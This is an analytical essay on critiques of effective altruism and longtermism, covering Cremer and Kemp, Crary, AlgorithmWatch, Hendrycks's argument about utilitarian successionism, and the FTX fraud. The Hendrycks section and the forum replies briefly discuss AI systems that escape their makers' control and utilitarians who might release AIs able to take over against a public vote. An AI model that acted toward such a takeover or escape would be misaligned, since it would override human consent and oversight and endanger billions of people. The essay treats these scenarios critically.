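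Häggström advises his own side to talk less about longtermism. He still accepts the argument, but thinks it is a needlessly roundabout way to persuade someone who could die from AI within years, and he suspects that talk of the next million years makes the danger sound remote. He also speculates that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to believe in a catastrophe that kills everyone equally.

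A change in messaging may not satisfy some critics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, adopts Gebru and Torres's genealogy of the movement and argues that the "humanity" it promises to liberate never really included Black and other marginalised people. The paper also repeats their claim that fear of apocalypse spurs members of the movement to build AGI first. Two and a half years after Gebru and Torres published their First Monday paper, its account of eugenics still gives critics a reason to distrust AI safety. Nobody has measured how far that paper widened the rift between AI ethicists and safety researchers, but it did give the ethicists a reason to reject safety researchers even when both sides want the same restrictions.

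### Torres up to September 2026

A colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge told Torres in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres disagreed strongly, but came to agree within months. That was about three years before FTX collapsed, so the fraud can't have caused Torres's break with the movement. The reasons Torres gives are intellectual, and concern whose thinking longtermists ignored, what their arguments assumed, and where utopias lead.

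The 2021 essays attacked longtermism, but by 2023 Torres was criticizing all seven ideologies. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres said the purpose of a new podcast was "to destroy the TESCREAL movement", immediately admitted that this was a bit grandiose, and justified the effort by the movement's power, citing Musk's role in the Trump administration and Vice President JD Vance's ties to Thiel. Yet by September 2026 that administration was attacking effective altruists by name, so people whom Torres had placed in or near one movement were now on opposite sides of a public fight. *TESCREAL*, Torres's entry for a reference work, keeps the original thesis and adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's roots.

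Torres's September 2026 essay on Anthropic's share sale begins instead with money and honesty. Torres complains that the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought an $18.5 million country house in Oxfordshire, and that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had a promotional budget of up to $10 million, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a publicity firm. MacAskill, meanwhile, was telling television viewers that he gave away half his income. Torres also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the first effective altruists, a label Amodei has not adopted. All these charges would be just as serious against a movement with no interest in the far future.

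## Objections to elite rule and to utilitarian futures

Torres's complaints about money and honesty are part of a wider argument about who decides humanity's future. Some critics say a small, rich and unrepresentative group is deciding for everyone. Others say the group's values would be dangerous whoever held them. More democratic institutions might satisfy the first critics, but only a change of philosophy could satisfy the others. A critic can also accept the values but object to how confidently people act on them.

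### A critique from inside the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised their own field while asking for more research on human extinction. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so for them an extra happy person makes the world better. The approach makes three claims:

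1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, largely because posthumans would live better lives than ours.
2. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.
3. People today have an overwhelming duty to prevent the failure, if necessary by exceptional means.

Cremer and Kemp admit that few authors hold every part of this, but they find parts of it in nearly all of the field's best-known books. In 2013, for example, Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life with little new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

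In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord tried to avoid building such a view into the definition. He wrote of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and argued that humanity should first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without already having some idea of what it is. They add that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

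Cremer and Kemp's claim that this whole package of values is a fringe position was a plausible guess. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be rarer still. But they had no survey of public attitudes to transhumanism, and they say that support for adding future people depends on context.

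They also say that being unpopular doesn't make a view wrong. They argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so giving one small minority special influence over the fate of the species is risky. They object mainly to the lack of consent, and to a lesser degree to the minority's confidence in its own theory, so the objection would apply equally to a small group of rich Kantians.

Cremer and Kemp thought it odd that the field's specialists in biological risk were willing to call for bans on dangerous experiments, while its writers on AI, including Ord, recommended research on aligned AGI instead of delay. They suggested that this was because advanced AI, unlike experiments on pathogens, is central to the utopia. Later events count against this explanation, because the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and Yudkowsky for a halt, though neither had given up hope of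 a great future. Häggström's explanation, that safety researchers feared looking like Luddites, fits the later calls to stop or pause better.

Effective altruists had a good reply on representation. People who care unusually strongly about a neglected subject will always be overrepresented in it, while people with other values run nearly everything else. Each group gets more of what it cares about than it would if every field had the same mix of people. Democratic governments also consult many interests before they pass a law, so dominating a small research field doesn't mean dominating policy.

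This reply works for a research institute. It is much weaker for measures that affect everyone, such as the pervasive surveillance Bostrom has considered as a way to prevent catastrophes. It is weaker still for AI companies, which can change people's lives without a legislature's approval.

The money is harder to democratise. Cremer said that senior researchers had urged the pair not to publish for fear of offending funders, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. She then proposed structural reforms and discussed them on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), whose notes link to a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Moskovitz and Tuna can lawfully ignore any vote that effective altruists might hold. Such a vote also wouldn't amount to public consent, because effective altruists are themselves unrepresentative of the public.

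Cremer and Kemp also propose separating the study of what could kill everyone from the study of which futures are best. AI safety would lose very little from this separation, because researchers who think AI might cause extinction can say so without mentioning posthumans, and nearly everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad.

### Crary's case against the method

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, thinks the problem goes deeper than who belongs to the movement. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, Crary (2023) challenges the assumption that a detached, impartial observer can measure wellbeing and compare it across countries, species and centuries. She argues that such an observer can't see injustice properly, because a wrong such as racism consists partly of its history and the institutions that sustain it. In her view, effective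 altruists therefore favour separate, measurable interventions that leave those institutions alone, and this appeals to rich donors because nobody asks how they got their wealth.

Longtermism then adds a reason to give present suffering lower priority. Crary's main example is climate change. Ord wrote that 13 degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess was that some people would survive 15 degrees. Crary thinks it is already a mistake to treat humanity's survival as the important question, because climate change is killing and displacing huge numbers of people now.

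Crary objects mainly to the values and to the method behind them. She also objects on grounds of consent, because tax exemptions let wealthy foundations spend money that voters could otherwise have allocated. Her essay appeared after FTX collapsed, but she calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event" and says the corruption would remain if everyone obeyed the law. She had already published an attack on effective altruism in the summer of 2021, so the scandal can't explain her hostility.

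Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from funding social movements or using the qualitative evidence that sociologists use. Crary answers that the abstract method rules this out, but she doesn't show why. A funder can study how a country's housing laws came to exclude a minority before estimating, perhaps poorly, what a campaign against those laws would achieve.

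Her complaint about practice is harder to answer. MacAskill has written that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but then recommends donating to effective charities, which is a strange way to pursue that goal.

In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argued that longtermists present AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, which helps AI leaders excuse the harm they do in pursuing it. Musk has said that his businesses "are philanthropy". Gyauch-Lewis (2026) similarly says in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted.

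Crary also doubted that language models would become "agentic", and called some beliefs about AGI's imminence "more religious than scientific". Companies were already selling models that carry out long tasks on their own, so her doubt about agents was out of date when she gave the talk. Her charge that longtermism gives AI companies ideological cover doesn't depend on that doubt. But longtermism provides this cover only if companies quote it selectively, citing how large the benefits of AI could be and leaving out the argument for patience. Bostrom's calculation favours very long delays for the sake of safety, which conflicts with the interests of a company in a race.

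### AlgorithmWatch on false precision

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. They object mostly to longtermists' confidence. They argue that longtermists multiply a probability that nobody can measure by a nearly infinite number of people, and that the result outweighs anything that affects only the present. Unlike a coin's bias, which anyone can check by tossing the coin repeatedly, the chance of extinction by AI is estimated by asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened.

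They argue that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could lead to failures of coordination that leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

But "about as plausible" is also a subjective probability about something unprecedented. Müller and Spielkamp rely on such judgments as much as longtermists do, and they concede that only empirical research could show how large the bias is. The case for AI safety also doesn't require infinite generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 80 million people. A sceptic can dispute the 1%, but that dispute is about the evidence on AI and doesn't depend on longtermism.

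The paper also objects to the values. People who think rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefits elsewhere, can't include those rights in an expected-value calculation. Müller and Spielkamp say the mathematics looks neutral but gives such views less weight. Greaves and MacAskill allow for serious moral prohibitions, but only as limits on an argument that otherwise adds up value.

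Müller and Spielkamp are less convincing about business. They say that longtermists conveniently worry about risks that don't threaten profits. On their account, if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to care. They overlook the cost of precautions. A law that banned companies from training a powerful model until they could show it was controllable would hurt their revenue at once. Technology investors don't find the movement convenient, since they attack it as a lobby for regulation.

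Their evidence of influence is more specific. Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but not that Katz changed anything Heinrich did.

### Does the movement fund itself?

Jacob Davis has few objections to effective altruism's philosophy, but he writes in Jacobin that the movement's founding principles now matter less than "building a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. In the database he uses, Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

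Davis argues that this spending fails the movement's own test, that a problem should be important, neglected and tractable. He says AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and not neglected, because Anthropic has just gone public at around $1.5 trillion. He adds that several lines of safety research, such as training models on human feedback, have made models more capable without solving alignment. In his view, the money mainly supports a self-selecting circle of researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

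The figures don't support a claim about the whole movement, because they cover only one funder, and GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes in poor countries. The argument from Anthropic's valuation also fails, because investors pay for expected profits, and a company can be highly valued even if few people study how to control its products. Davis makes a serious point that safety research can speed up AI, and acknowledges that many effective altruists make it too.

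A closed circle is usual in a new field, where people apply for grants from the funders who trained them. To show favouritism, Davis would need evidence that funders turn down better proposals from outsiders.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more troubling loop. "Moloch" is rationalist slang for a bad outcome that everyone's incentives produce and nobody wants. Effective altruists decided AI safety was a top cause, so some joined AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable and made those employees rich. The employees now donate to effective altruist organisations, including ones that evaluate and oversee the same companies.

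An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if everyone involved is honest. The conflict is likely to grow. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the 2025 grants of six aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion and notes that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

These complaints are about conduct and concentrated money, and they concern the movement's values only where a donor's interests might distort them. Some people in AI safety accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field assumed that a few very smart people with enough money could save the world without anyone's permission. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists the concentration of human power among the neglected problems that effective altruists should work on. Critics may find that hard to accept from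 a movement whose largest funder depends mostly on one couple's fortune.

### Beckstead's passage on rich countries

Crary cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, "On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future", as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thinking. By her account, Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive.

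On this reasoning, the value of saving a life is the good it does the person saved plus the good of everything that follows from it. If the effects on the far future are large enough, they far outweigh the good done to that person. Saving one life can then matter much more than saving another, even if both are equally precious to the people living them.

Beckstead later added a note to the passage. He denied thinking that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and wrote that public health work should generally give priority to worse-off countries. The note is compatible with the original passage. If a donor can save a life for $4,000 in a poor country or $400,000 in a rich one, saving the life in the rich country would have to do 100 times as much good before the donor should prefer it.

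But in that calculation, the only reason to favor the poor is that saving them costs less. Crary complains that Beckstead never gave up the reasoning itself, and she is right that the note does not retract it. A longtermist can reject Beckstead's factual premise, since nobody knows the distant effects of saving one person. Anyone who thinks usefulness should not affect whom we rescue has to reject the theory, or at least limit it. The objection is therefore mainly to the theory's values, and secondarily to confidence in a guess about innovation.

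### Hendrycks on happy AIs

Beckstead's calculation ranked some people above others. Dan Hendrycks fears that the same kind of reasoning could rank AI systems above all of us. He directs the Center for AI Safety and thinks that AI could cause human extinction, so he has no quarrel with AI safety as a cause. His September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues in steps:

1. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of wellbeing and give no preference to humans.
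2. If AI systems can feel, their wellbeing counts as much as ours.
3. AIs might get far more pleasure from each unit of energy, and might vastly outnumber people.
4. The best use of resources would then be to make AIs happy, even if humans went without.
5. Nobody controls the future precisely, so at some point people may have to choose between making human survival safe and keeping open the chance of such a cosmos.
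6. Some utilitarians would choose the cosmos.

The fifth step matters most, because it lets Hendrycks grant that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company wants humanity to die. Suppose a future under permanent human control would be worth 1% as much as a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Someone who simply maximises expected value should then prefer a gamble with a 2% chance of that cosmos and a 98% chance of extinction. MacAskill's model has the same structure, since it values a typical surviving future at 10% of the best one. He doesn't recommend such a gamble, but his scale would allow it unless he added a further principle.

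Hendrycks gives the example of a public vote to keep humans in charge of every part of society. Utilitarians who saw this as a harmful "lock-in" might be tempted to release AIs that share their values and can take over. Doing so would override people's consent and risk their lives.

He also quotes a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks calls the human share a terrarium. But 0.01% of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster is a billion stars, which most people would happily accept if someone could guarantee them. His better point is that nobody can guarantee that share, and that the paper's priorities suggest what Shulman and Bostrom would choose if they had to.

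### Two routes to successionism

Utilitarians can arrive at successionism, the acceptance of AI as humanity's replacement, because they care about total wellbeing, not who has it. Some accelerationists reach it because they value intelligence, complexity or the use of energy, and regard smarter machines as evolution's next step. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, said of human extinction, "I think it would be OK" if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step.

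Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because their view sounds kind and they can argue for it openly. He says Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the danger to any intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", the danger to humans. If happy AIs inherited the universe after humans died out, hx-risk would have been large and x-risk negligible.

How common are such views among people who build AI? Hendrycks writes that "a large fraction" of them are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. He offers four kinds of evidence:

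| Evidence | Weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because it will be fitter to survive | These are one person's estimates, and Hendrycks cites no survey behind them |
| Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei; Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to MacAskill | People often disagree with their housemates, spouses and former spouses about philosophy |
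| Sutton, Page and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon have spoken in favour of succession | Hendrycks himself classes them as accelerationists, not utilitarians |
| Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover | Neither writes as an AI company employee, and Davidson is comparing AI rule with rule by a single human |

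Hendrycks also says that effective altruists hold the main leadership positions on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he gives no names or numbers. His evidence shows that successionists exist and that some are eminent, but not that utilitarian successionists are common at AI companies. The most eminent people he quotes didn't reach the view through utilitarianism. If Critch's 10% estimate is right, it is alarming, but an anonymous survey of company staff would be far better evidence.

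Anthropic's staff have played down the connection to effective altruism. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes Daniela Amodei telling Wired that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and Askell saying that it's "not a theme of the organization". The post treats these answers as evasive, given who their husbands are or were. Even if they were, hiding links to effective altruism doesn't show that someone is willing to let humanity die.

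Hendrycks may have a conflict of interest, because he advises xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and most of his examples come from Anthropic. Readers can check his argument for themselves, so the possible conflict doesn't justify rejecting it, but it does make better evidence of how common such examples are more desirable.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks wants AI systems to follow something closer to commonsense morality. He offers "eigenism", a theory on which each of us should weight another's wellbeing by how closely we are connected. In symbols, if *w* is how well someone's life goes and *c* is the strength of my connection to them, then I should maximise

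the sum of *c* × *w* over everyone affected.

A utilitarian sets every weight *c* to 1. An egoist sets it to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. An eigenist gives her children a high weight, strangers a lower one and unfamiliar AIs presumably a very low one. Under the eigenist's weights, parents may favour their own children, and humanity does not have to give its resources to machines.

Stated this simply, the theory may not block the conclusion that Hendrycks fears. Even if each simulated mind has a low weight, enough of them could still outweigh humanity. Bostrom estimated room for 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time, or 10²⁸ for each of ten billion humans. If each mind were as happy as a human, its weight would have to be more than 10²⁸ times smaller than a human's for humanity's total to be larger. An eigenist can set the weight to exactly zero or cap the total, but then the zero or the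 cap protects humanity, and the idea of connection adds little.

Another problem is that an AI given eigenism could have more reason to favour machines than an impartial AI would. It would weight wellbeing by its own connections, and the closest of these might be to its own copies. Hendrycks would have to show that such systems would have their strongest ties to humans.

### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

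The person who posted Hendrycks's essay to the forum disagreed with much of it but recommended it as a fair account of how some effective altruists think. In the discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter did not recognise this picture, because effective altruists seemed to them almost obsessed with preventing extinction. The commenter added that a utilitarian might doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear that they would suffer.

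Hendrycks rejects impartiality because it leads to a conclusion that most people find appalling. Another objection was that slave owners could have rejected impartiality for a similar reason, since it would have required them to free their slaves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unpopularity refutes a moral theory, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's complaint about democracy, which is that even if the utilitarians are right, they would be risking the lives of billions of people who haven't agreed.

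One commenter asked whether Eigenism would justify sexism or nationalism, since people often feel closer to others of their own sex or country. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. But the commenter, citing a table in the theory's founding paper, said that it gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. A theory with that result can't claim to match common sense.

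The most important reply for AI safety was that successionism is a poor reason to rush. An AI that escapes its makers' control will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, which may not include anyone's wellbeing, even its own. Someone who wants a universe of happy AIs therefore has to solve alignment first. Another commenter objected that an uncontrolled AI might still be good at making itself happy, which is possible but reckless to count on. For now, a utilitarian successionist and Hendrycks should want much of the same safety research. They would want different things once somebody knew how to build AI with chosen values and had to decide whether humans should stay in charge.

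### Too partial or too impartial?

The critics want incompatible changes. Crary condemns longtermists for caring too little about poor and racialised people suffering today. Compact attacks effective altruists for believing that every sentient being has the same moral claim on us, wherever and whenever it lives, and Hendrycks would build unequal weights into morality itself. Effective altruists therefore can't end the hostility by revising their values. If they moved towards Hendrycks's view by favouring the people closest to them, for example, they would offend Crary more than they do now.

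In November 2026 Williams faulted effective altruists for their close ties to AI companies and for their willingness to let AI inherit the future, and he called on humanists to lead instead. The first objection is to the movement's position and the second to its values, so they need different remedies. Independent funding would address the conflict of interest without changing the movement's philosophy, while a humanist leading an organisation that depends on Anthropic's money would still have that conflict.

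Hendrycks and Williams share effective altruists' fear of AI, and their hostility to the movement is at least partly about values. This bears on what provoked the backlash, because neither attacks effective altruists in order to keep AI unregulated. Hendrycks would let the government block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, and Williams complains that the movement is too compromised to stop the industry. If humanists do take over the field, they will also have to find other money, because Coefficient Giving pays for so much of the work.

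## The FTX collapse and whether the philosophy caused it

For most of 2022 the movement had a second very rich funder, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. By the end of that year his companies were bankrupt, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for defrauding their customers. Many people hold the movement's philosophy partly responsible for the fraud.

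### From a lunch to a bankruptcy

William MacAskill says in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that he first met Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012, before giving a talk in Boston. Bankman-Fried was a student whose parents were consequentialists or close to it, and had been active on a forum about utilitarian ethics. MacAskill was promoting "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried asked some animal welfare groups whether they would rather have his time or his money. They chose the money, and he went to work for the trading firm Jane Street.

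In 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that they planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Donors from the movement provided the capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

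FTX followed in 2019. It was an exchange, where customers deposited money and traded with each other. Unlike a bank, which lends out deposits, an exchange is supposed to keep them available at all times. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion. Bankman-Fried put Nick Beckstead in charge of his foundation, and MacAskill became an unpaid adviser. In less than nine months of 2022 the foundation's Future Fund gave away more than $160 million, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

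In November 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits but couldn't, because Alameda had been using the money. More than $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty to fraud, as did Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Bankman-Fried went to trial in late 2023 and a jury convicted him. He was sentenced to 25 years in federal prison (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*).

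Over a million people could not withdraw their money from FTX. MacAskill says in Making Sense's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* that customers will eventually get back what their accounts were worth in November 2022, since much of the money had gone into investments that were hard to sell quickly. Customers who held bitcoin still missed its later rise, and those who needed their savings that winter could not use them.

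### What leaders had heard

The trouble at Alameda started within months. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and keeping poor results from investors. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused, so all four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

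Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Bankman-Fried also sat on the US board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices against him in 2018 and took no action. He left the board in 2019.

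MacAskill's account in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) is milder. He remembers hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return. He discounted this because the investor most involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda, and because the people who left had expected the firm to fail. When it made billions instead, several of them decided they had misjudged him, and some put their savings on FTX.

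A reader pointed out that everything on MacAskill's list concerns competence, while TIME's sources say they told him about dishonesty. The evidence favours TIME, whose reporters saw an email in which a senior figure said they had raised Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who dismissed it as "rumor". Bouscal's claim that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay is weaker, because Bouscal heard about the call from her afterwards. MacAskill says the person concerned doesn't think he meant to intimidate them, and that he remembers the argument being about something else.

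Nobody warned of a theft on this scale. In November 2021, one forum member estimated a 10% annual risk of customers losing their money, but was thinking of hacks and bad investments, and lowered the estimate to 5% the following March. Professional investors also missed the fraud, so it would be unfair to blame philosophers for failing to detect it.

They had an easier decision about whether to recommend him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The warnings of 2018 were a good reason to answer more cautiously, despite the later goodwill of former critics. That goodwill was weak reassurance because, as another commenter observed, staying close to FTX by then meant staying close to its money. A former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME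 that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich, and called it "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist".

### The inquiries

Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. One of its trustees was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser there. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) says the Commission opened a formal inquiry in December 2022 because of these apparent conflicts of interest and found no evidence of improper conduct. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding that its trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" to protect its assets.

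Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reports that the charity agreed to repay about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. It also reports that Zachary Robinson, then interim chief executive of the charity's US arm, said an internal investigation found no evidence that trustees knew of the fraud.

These findings clear the trustees of complicity but don't settle whether leaders handled the 2018 warnings well. The Commission focused mainly on risks to one charity, and Mintz, the law firm that carried out the internal investigation, worked for that charity. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum kept asking for an independent investigation into the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried.

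### The bet

In early 2022, in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a hypothetical game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried accepted the game on the condition that the two Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

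The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Someone who is risk-neutral cares only about that total, however widely the outcomes are spread. If the value of the world is 1, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, which is better than not playing. The same is true of every later round, because the players again stake everything they have. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ and the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

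| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Value if every round is won | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 1 in 400 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | 2.69 |

After ten rounds the average has risen by 22%, but in more than 99.8% of cases nobody is left. The whole average comes from the one case in about 840 where every round goes well. The risk-neutral player never reaches a point where stopping looks better, and anyone who plays forever is certain to lose everything.

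A cautious gambler offered the same odds would stake only 2% of her money each time if she maximised the expected logarithm of her wealth. This is a common way to model people who value each extra dollar less than the last. Philanthropists have a reason to be bolder. A second billion dollars adds little to a billionaire's comfort, but until the good opportunities run out, each billion donated could save about 250,000 people at $4,000 a life. Ellison had gone further on her blog, where she endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage.

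The forum post *Flipping out* defends the player. It argues that if each round makes the world better in expectation, there is no paradox, and our intuitions are just bad at handling such cases. That position is consistent, but most people will take the near-certainty of extinction as a reason to reject risk neutrality. The post also concedes that critics have a point about Bankman-Fried, who seems to have talked about such bets a lot.

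### From the bet to the fraud

People can be willing to take long shots without being willing to steal. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* quotes Karnofsky as saying that Open Philanthropy would support work "more than 90 percent likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. The foundation takes such risks with money its donors gave for that purpose. FTX's customers had not agreed to anything similar, and they would have gained nothing if Alameda's investments had done well.

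To justify using customers' deposits, a person also needs the premise that only consequences count. A utilitarian has to count the customers' losses, but if $4,000 taken from a cryptocurrency trader would save a child's life, the total may still favour taking it. Utilitarians have usually replied that theft destroys trust, that thieves misjudge their chances of getting away with it, and that a firm rule against stealing therefore does more good than deciding case by case. Other moral theories forbid the theft even if it would do more good overall, a prohibition philosophers call a side constraint.

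Bankman-Fried's theory seems to have had no such constraint. He agreed when Cowen called him a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Cowen then asked which implications he would refuse to accept, and he declined to name a limit. So he had publicly accepted premises that could permit the fraud, but that doesn't show that he acted on them.

MacAskill doesn't think the philosophy caused the collapse. He had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but none appeared. In his view, the plan made no sense under any set of values, because Alameda put about $5.5 billion into investments it couldn't sell quickly, and the possible gains were small compared with the risk of ruin. He also doesn't think the managers knew enough to make such a calculation. In June 2022 they believed that Alameda owed FTX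 $16 billion, then learned that a software error had made the debt look twice as large as it was. They also discovered that both companies had been counting the same $8 billion as their own.

The chaos is good evidence against a careful master plan. The argument from irrationality is weaker, because a man who overrates his judgement can easily mistake a terrible bet for a good one. And carelessness can't explain what happened after June. By MacAskill's own account, the managers knew about the $8 billion five months before the collapse, but customers learned of it only when they tried to withdraw their money.

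Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) sets Judge Kaplan's remarks at sentencing beside Bankman-Fried's exchange with Cowen. Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as a man willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on earth, and said he had known that Alameda was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. Kaplan evidently thought the bet revealed something about Bankman-Fried's character, but it doesn't prove that he reasoned his way to fraud from utilitarian premises. Someone who simply wanted power and comfort might also have spent the money on political donations and property.

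Torres argues that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried, because he learned from earning to give that working for what MacAskill had called "immoral organizations" is acceptable if the donations do enough good. That reasoning resembles an excuse for fraud, since both use good done elsewhere to justify harm done at work. But thousands of people can earn to give in legal jobs without committing fraud.

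The early history of Alameda is a better test. Bouscal said almost everyone who joined at the start was an effective altruist. So the people who demanded proper accounts, confronted Bankman-Fried and resigned held much the same philosophy as he did. Effective altruism alone can't explain why he behaved so differently from them. A narrower set of beliefs might explain it, if those who stayed were the ones readiest to gamble. In the forum post *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, someone within the movement uses Ryan Carey's phrase "risky beneficentrism" for these beliefs and argues that effective altruists should openly reject them.

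### Ordinary fraud, weak controls and a bubble

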